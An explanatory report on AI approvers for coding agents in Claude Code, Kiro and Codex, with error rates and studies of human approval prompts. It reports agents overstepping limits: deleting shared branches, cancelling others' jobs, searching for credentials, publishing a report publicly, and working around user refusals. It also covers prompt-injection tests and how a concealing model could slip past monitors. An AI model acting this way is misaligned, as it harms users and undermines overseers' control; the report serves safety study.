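Three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Kiro and Codex, now offer an automatic approver. In each, a language model reviews a proposed call without a trial run like Caper's. Anthropic has published the most detail about its version, called auto mode, and outside researchers have tested it.

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes this default as safe but notes that it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers turned the checks off. Anthropic intended auto mode as a middle course between these two approaches.

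### Which calls skip review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from the same month, sorts calls into three tiers.

| Tier | Calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change any state, such as file reads and text searches, and calls that the user's own rules allow | They run at once |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | They run at once |
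| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the computer | The classifier decides |

The first tier follows the usual rule about side effects, and users can extend it, for example by always allowing a code formatter. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

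The second tier relies on developers being able to review edits in version control and restore the earlier text, so routine coding doesn't have to wait for a classifier. This reasoning suits source code better than files that a running service reads, because the service may act on an edit before anyone reverts it.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own messages and the results of its calls from the classifier's input.

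Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the classifier judges the action itself and the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, an agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was definitely its own.

Hostile instructions usually enter a session through tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the request because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

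The classifier loses some useful information this way. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of jobs or made it up. But when Anthropic showed the classifier everything, it did worse on the company's test of agents that exceed their instructions. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

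The classifier works from more than twenty rules about what to block, along with some exceptions and a description of which servers and services the user trusts. Its instructions treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic illustrates this with cases adapted from its internal incident log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a Git project. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.
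- A user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, without knowing whose it was.
- An agent that met a login error searched through settings files for other credentials it could use.

In all three cases the agent was trying to help. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists incidents in which agents from several other vendors, including Replit and Cursor, also went beyond what the user had authorised.

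The classifier runs in two stages to save time and money. The first stage outputs only a yes or a no, and its instructions favour blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage processes the same material with reasoning before giving a decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Agents that start other agents need extra checks. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally appear, so every task looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it. It also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns its work, in case something it read misled it.

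### What happens after a block

In the March design, the agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job, not a way around the decision. It can then continue without the user, so it often needs only one more attempt after a false block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process.

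A block can also help the user when the agent has misunderstood the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped the second attempt and asked the user what to do next.

### What has changed since March

Anthropic has revised the design often. By September 2026, its product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, differed from the March post in several ways.

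| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 by default |
| What the classifier sees | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls other than simple lookups, the project's instruction file and some facts about the environment |
| Edits inside the project | Run without review | Run without review, except for protected files |
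| Sending changes to the main branch | Blocked by default | Allowed by default, subject to checks on the content |
| Repeated blocks with no user present | The process ends | The action doesn't run, but the agent continues |

The protected files include Git's own folder, shell startup files and Claude Code's settings. Edits to them can have the delayed effects described earlier.

Some of the new facts about the environment concern hidden dependencies. Before running a Git command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Auto mode also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one.

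Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier, and another rule covers a gap this creates. A deletion command may use a variable that stands for a folder, and the folder's real name may appear only in an earlier result. The classifier can't tell what such a command would delete, so it blocks the command. The agent can try again with the folder's real name written out, and the classifier then judges the new command.

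Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from sending code to the shared repository, even though the default rules allow it. The restriction is lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

Auto mode began as a preview for customers on one plan. In August, Anthropic announced plans to make it the default on several subscription plans. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which is based on a version from November, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, while runs without a user still start in the mode that prompts for approval.

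### The company's error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of calls. The figures for ordinary calls are the share the classifier wrongly blocked, and the other figures are the share of dangerous calls it missed.

| Test set | Number of calls | Error with the first stage alone | Error with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
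| Real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. It leaves out actions nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

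In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

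A better description of the action wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't solve the problem with the deletion in the office session. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent may issue a refund until someone withdraws its authority.

Later tests suggest that the classifier has improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted,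 so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use and doesn't replace the 17%.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The launch announcement included a warning that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that case in April. They wrote 128 requests about four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files.

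One request might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The test environment contains that job and others with similar names that belong to other people or other tickets. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many items they could cover, and whether a mistake would affect a minor system or an important one. For each request, a fixed rule determines which items the user has authorised the agent to change.

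Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks with auto mode on, in isolated containers with stand-ins for the real systems. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model labelled each action by whether it affected only authorised items, and a person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44.

| Actions | Number | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
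|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 160 | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project, which skip review | 93 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 81% describes auto mode as a whole, and the 70.3% describes the classifier. Only the 70.3% is the same kind of rate as Anthropic's 17%, and even these two come from very different sets of actions. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side and counted any change to an unauthorised item as unsafe, including changes to minor systems. Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work that somebody had refused or flagged. Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

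The unreviewed edits are a fault in the design, not in the classifier's judgement. The test projects kept lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary project files, so editing one of those files could amount to cancelling a job. Version control can restore the list, but it might not restore the job in a real system. Tasks that involved removing stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, auto mode as a whole would still have missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%, so this weakness explains only part of the result.

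The classifier was stricter when the request concerned an important system, allowing 74.7% of unauthorised actions instead of 88.1% but blocking 34.8% of authorised ones instead of 9.2%. It seems to have responded more to the system's name than to what the user had asked for.

Auto mode made little difference to task outcomes. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no approver, a difference of four tasks. The rate rose most for tasks that involved restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%. Ji and colleagues credit the classifier with blocking unauthorised restarts, but their figures include only one correct block among those tasks, so most of the improvement probably has another cause, such as chance.

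The test covers one model and a version of auto mode that predates the changes described above. The classifier now receives more information about Git projects, but nobody appears to have repeated the test. The test is still good evidence that a low error rate in ordinary work doesn't carry over to requests whose limits are unclear.

### Kiro's third option

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, added an automatic approver called "Approve for me" in November 2026. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) explains that the approver first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. A language model reviews any action the rules don't cover. It approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers those it can't classify to the user.

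Auto mode usually allows or blocks an action without asking the user, and asks only after repeated blocks. Kiro can ask about the first doubtful action. In the office session, it could let the agent move the meeting and ask about deleting last month's entry, without judging whether the user would mind. Kiro also goes back to asking if three steps in a row contain a blocked action, and its prompt includes the reason.

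During a week of use inside the company, about 70% of actions were covered by rules, and the model reviewed the other 30%. It approved roughly 97% of those without asking the user, referred about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. For every 1,000 actions, that is about 300 reviews, six questions to the user and at most three blocks.

These figures show that Kiro rarely interrupts people, but Giri and Raina give no error rates, so we can't tell whether it interrupts them at the right moments. Asking a person about low-confidence calls helps only if the model gives dangerous calls low confidence, and the approver in Yan's experiment gave high confidence to most of the ones it missed. Anthropic's misses could be of the same kind, since its classifier often concluded that the user had consented.

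### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

In OpenAI's Codex, whether an action needs approval depends first on where it takes place. By default, commands run in a sandbox that the computer enforces. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands, but can't reach the network. Auto-review, the automatic approver, evaluates only requests to go beyond these limits.

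OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists five such requests: a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the workspace, a visit to a new website, or a call to an outside tool whose effect annotations or settings require approval. The sandbox therefore lets some actions run without review, as the first two tiers do in auto mode, but it also covers shell commands.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to Auto-review, and each would otherwise have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

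Most actions therefore need no review, but neither do harmful actions inside the workspace. Codex could run "make clean" without consulting Auto-review even if the command deletes the source code, as in the earlier example, because that code is inside the workspace. Claude Code would send the same command to the classifier, which might still have to judge it without the contents of the Makefile. Wu and colleagues exposed this weakness in their tests.

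Auto-review receives more information than auto mode's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant calls with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent could have written to influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic have made opposite choices about how much information to give the reviewer, and no published test compares the two with everything else held equal.

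In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented requests in which the agent went too far and missed the other 9.7%. That isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 17% miss rate, because Anthropic used real cases. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

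One test did include both products. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack them by hiding instructions in content the agents read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the models already differed greatly without an approver, with attacks succeeding in 0.09% of attempts against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks, while there were almost none for auto mode to prevent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

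When Auto-review denies a request, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The agent's current turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but Auto-review checks the retry again.

OpenAI doesn't rely on Auto-review alone. Its staff use Codex with a list of permitted websites, fixed rules for common read-only commands, and settings that employees can't override (OpenAI, 2026). Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

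### How rare danger affects the results

An approver's error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the calls it reviews are dangerous. If ten of 1,000 calls are dangerous, an approver with Anthropic's published rates for both stages would, on average, miss 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 dangerous calls and block 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4 harmless ones.

| Error rates used | Dangerous calls missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
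|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 0.7 | 84 | 10% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 | 4 | 68% |
| The classifier in the test by Ji and colleagues | 7.0 | 316 | 1% |

The second stage prevents about 80 false blocks but lets one more dangerous action through. The last row indicates how badly the same approver could do when many requests are ambiguous. Few ordinary requests are as ambiguous as those in the test, so the row doesn't predict usual performance.

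If only one call in 1,000 is dangerous, auto mode still blocks about four harmless calls for every 1,000 it checks, but catches only 0.83 dangerous ones on average, so just 17% of its blocks are correct. Users who see mostly mistaken blocks might conclude that the approver is useless, even though it still catches 83% of dangerous calls.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often real calls are dangerous. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. But each run contains many calls, and benchmark designers choose situations that invite mistakes. Anthropic's data give a rough upper limit for its own employees. If the 0.4% includes every call that auto mode blocked in their ordinary sessions, and auto mode catches 83% of dangerous calls, then at most about one call in 200 was dangerous. If auto mode catches only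 30%, as in the test by Ji and colleagues, the limit is about one in 75.

### When a call should run without asking

In principle, the choice between running a call and asking about it depends on three quantities. The call should run without asking if

p × H < C

where p is the probability that the call does harm, H is the cost of that harm, and C is the cost of asking.

Suppose an approval prompt takes 15 seconds of a developer's time, worth 25 cents. A command with a 1% chance of deleting a file that would cost $10 to replace has an expected cost of 10 cents, so it should run without approval. A command with a 0.1% chance of destroying a $100,000 database has an expected cost of $100, so the agent should ask first.

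The rule is much harder to apply to rare disasters. For the database, the two sides are equal when p is 2.5 in a million. To be 95% confident that a command's risk is lower than that, someone would need to observe about 1.2 million harmless runs under conditions like those in which the agent will use it.

None of the three quantities is easy to measure. Classifiers that answer yes or no give no probability, and the error rates above are averages, although the rates vary widely between kinds of request. The severity of the harm depends on facts that an approver often lacks, such as whether a backup exists. Companies can count prompts, and Kiro asked before 15.8% of calls in one sample week, but the time spent answering doesn't measure the disruption to the person's work or the effect on how carefully they read the next prompt.

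*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent permissions, proposes a rule that needs no probabilities. The rule scores each call on how confidential its data are, how hard its effects are to reverse, and how widely they spread. The call may run if its highest score is below the current level of trust in the system. Leaving out probabilities makes the rule simpler to apply, but it then treats a very unlikely disaster the same as a likely one, and somebody still has to choose the scores and the level of trust.

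Whether auto mode's second stage is worth having also depends on the unknown share of dangerous calls. If one reviewed call in 100 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile only when a missed danger is less than about 77 times as harmful as a false block. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit rises to about 7,800 times. A false block that leads to just one retry does little harm, so using only the stricter first stage might be better for an agent with access to a production database.

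The formula also assumes that asking for approval prevents the harm. If the person would refuse only half of the dangerous calls, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the comparison becomes 0.5 × p × H < C. A less reliable person weakens the case for asking but doesn't make the call any safer. When the possible loss is large, blocking the call or removing the agent's access may be better.

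## How people respond to approval prompts

People refuse very few of the calls that agents ask them to approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97%. Amazon's figures for Kiro are similar. In a one-week sample of command-line sessions, Giri and Raina found that Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls and that users approved 97.1% of those requests, which works out to about five refusals per 1,000 calls.

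Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In the Kiro sample, 13.4% of sessions began with a setting that lets every tool run without approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the equivalent mode, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Both companies sell an automatic alternative to these prompts and published the figures while promoting it. The counts may still be accurate, but the companies chose which ones to publish.

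### What a high approval rate leaves open

If nearly all the calls are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose a person never refuses a wanted call by mistake. If 3% of the calls they are asked about are unwanted and they refuse all of those, they approve 97% of the calls. If 20% are unwanted and they refuse only 15% of those, they still approve 97%, but 17 of every 100 calls are unwanted calls that they approved.

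Decision times would help to separate these cases, because nobody can judge a long, unfamiliar command in half a second, but neither company reports them. Anthropic does report that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so users don't approve everything they see. The gap doesn't prove that people ignore the smaller requests, because a plan offers more to disagree with and users may reject one only to ask for a revision.

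The clearest evidence comes from planting a dangerous request among ordinary ones, since the right answer is then known.

### An experiment with planted dangers

Anthropic tested how people respond to approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

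| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have allowed the other 11%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%.

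Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless Anthropic randomized where the command appeared, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through prompts from the start.

The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine prompts, but much weaker evidence of how often developers miss one in their own code. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Anthropic doesn't report whether they earned more for being careful or for finishing quickly. It calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" under a chart, so it is unclear how many had the experience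 to recognise a dangerous command.

Anthropic also does not list the kinds of danger or report how many harmless commands either side blocked, so the comparison covers only missed dangers. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. When Ji and colleagues gave auto mode ambiguous requests, its classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed.

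Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Auto mode's percentage may also be lower because some sessions were flagged for actions that auto mode then blocked, which wouldn't be evidence about manual approval.

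### Habituation and supervision

Researchers found similar problems with prompts long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises three studies. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog out of habit if it resembles ones they know. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. Salerno and colleagues also review work which found that attention can fall with repeated exposure, an effect called habituation. Habituation may well be stronger with coding agents, because they can produce dozens of prompts in an afternoon, while browser warnings appear only occasionally.

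In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of developers said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of repeated, similar requests, "after that, I stopped caring". Another said they often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

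In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts. The survey relies on people's own accounts, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because many people had answered too quickly.

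People can approve fewer actions by hand without supervising the agent less. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, found that oversight starts as early as configuration and planning and continues as people verify the agent's work. A person who clicks through a prompt may still be watching what the agent does, but noticing a mistake after the call has run is too late if the call can't be undone.

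### What only the user knows

Although people miss so much, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues against leaving every decision to software, because some decisions depend on facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. For example, whether an agent may delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user works with them. A better model can't recover an intention that nobody has written down, but the user can state it.

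They also cite industry practice as evidence. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 systems they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a model to infer what the user intended. That argument quickly became outdated because Claude Code, Codex and Kiro now let a model approve calls.

A stronger argument for asking users is that they know what they intended. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which the user would have caught. The experiment with paid testers couldn't measure this advantage, because the project wasn't theirs and the planted command was dangerous regardless of intent. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

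The difficulty is getting people to use what they know at the moment they see a prompt.

### Fewer prompts

One proposal is to have software decide the clear cases and ask people only about the rest, so that they can give each prompt more attention. Wang and colleagues recommend research on combining software and human decisions in this way. An experiment by Yan suggests that showing people fewer prompts may not be enough.

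Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group got an approval prompt for every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions run without approval, and the group got prompts for the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group set the "allow", "ask" or "never" rules described earlier.

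| How the system decided | Prompts per person | Share of excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model asked about doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Most of the second group's prompts concerned excessive actions, yet its members blocked no more of these actions than people who were asked about every action. The third group did worst, mainly because people who chose "ask" then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw in prompts, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The third group's prompts excluded anything covered by "allow" or "never", so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the rules left most decisions to prompts that people then accepted. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

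The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from removing hundreds of prompts, because eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue. It also suggests that the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers may not be a fixed human limit. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions rather than commands, and excessive actions were common rather than rare. Either difference could have helped them, although some of the excessive actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, posed little danger.

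Yan suggests narrower rules as a remedy. After a user has approved several messages to one person, for instance, the system could offer to stop asking about messages to that person but keep asking about others. Salerno and colleagues warn that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or deadlines. Yan would have the user confirm the new rule, but a tired user may click through that prompt too.

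For actions that the agent can undo, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If nobody responds, the work continues, and missing the warning does little harm.

### Prompts that show effects

Even an attentive person can't make a good decision from a prompt that omits the important facts. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse they collected. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effects on files. Some reports fell into both groups.

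The effects reports that Caper gives its approver could help people too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a test in which 80 unpaid volunteers tried a related idea. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send "report.csv", which it built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a conventional prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

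Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
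| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice, the last version said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user had to compare this with the original instruction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect seems to have helped further, but this could be due to chance. The adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 with either version.

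Better prompts take longer to answer. At the median times in this study, a person would need about 27 minutes to answer 100 prompts with short descriptions and about 55 minutes to answer 100 with statements of effects. Half the requests in the study were forbidden, which would have kept the volunteers more alert than ordinary work does. An organisation would therefore probably have to show fewer prompts before it could expect anyone to read longer ones.

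Salerno and colleagues say the prompt should also show whether the agent can undo the action. Their interviewees treat deleting a recoverable file very differently from making an irreversible system change. Software could save its stronger warnings for irreversible actions.

### Approving plans and approaches

Approving a plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding with one answer before the agent starts work. This fits the problems developers notice most often. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and 34% because of a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users reject plans at a high rate, which suggests that they do consider them.

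A plan can't cover everything, though. "Rebuild the project" is a sensible step, but a user reading it can't tell that this project's Makefile deletes the source code. The agent may also depart from the plan after the user has approved it. In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted further checks before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them when instructions were ambiguous. Harnesses could interrupt at these points instead of asking about every command of a certain type.

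Refusals also need a wider scope. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing a single action, such as reading the password file, and ruling out every approach that needs the password.
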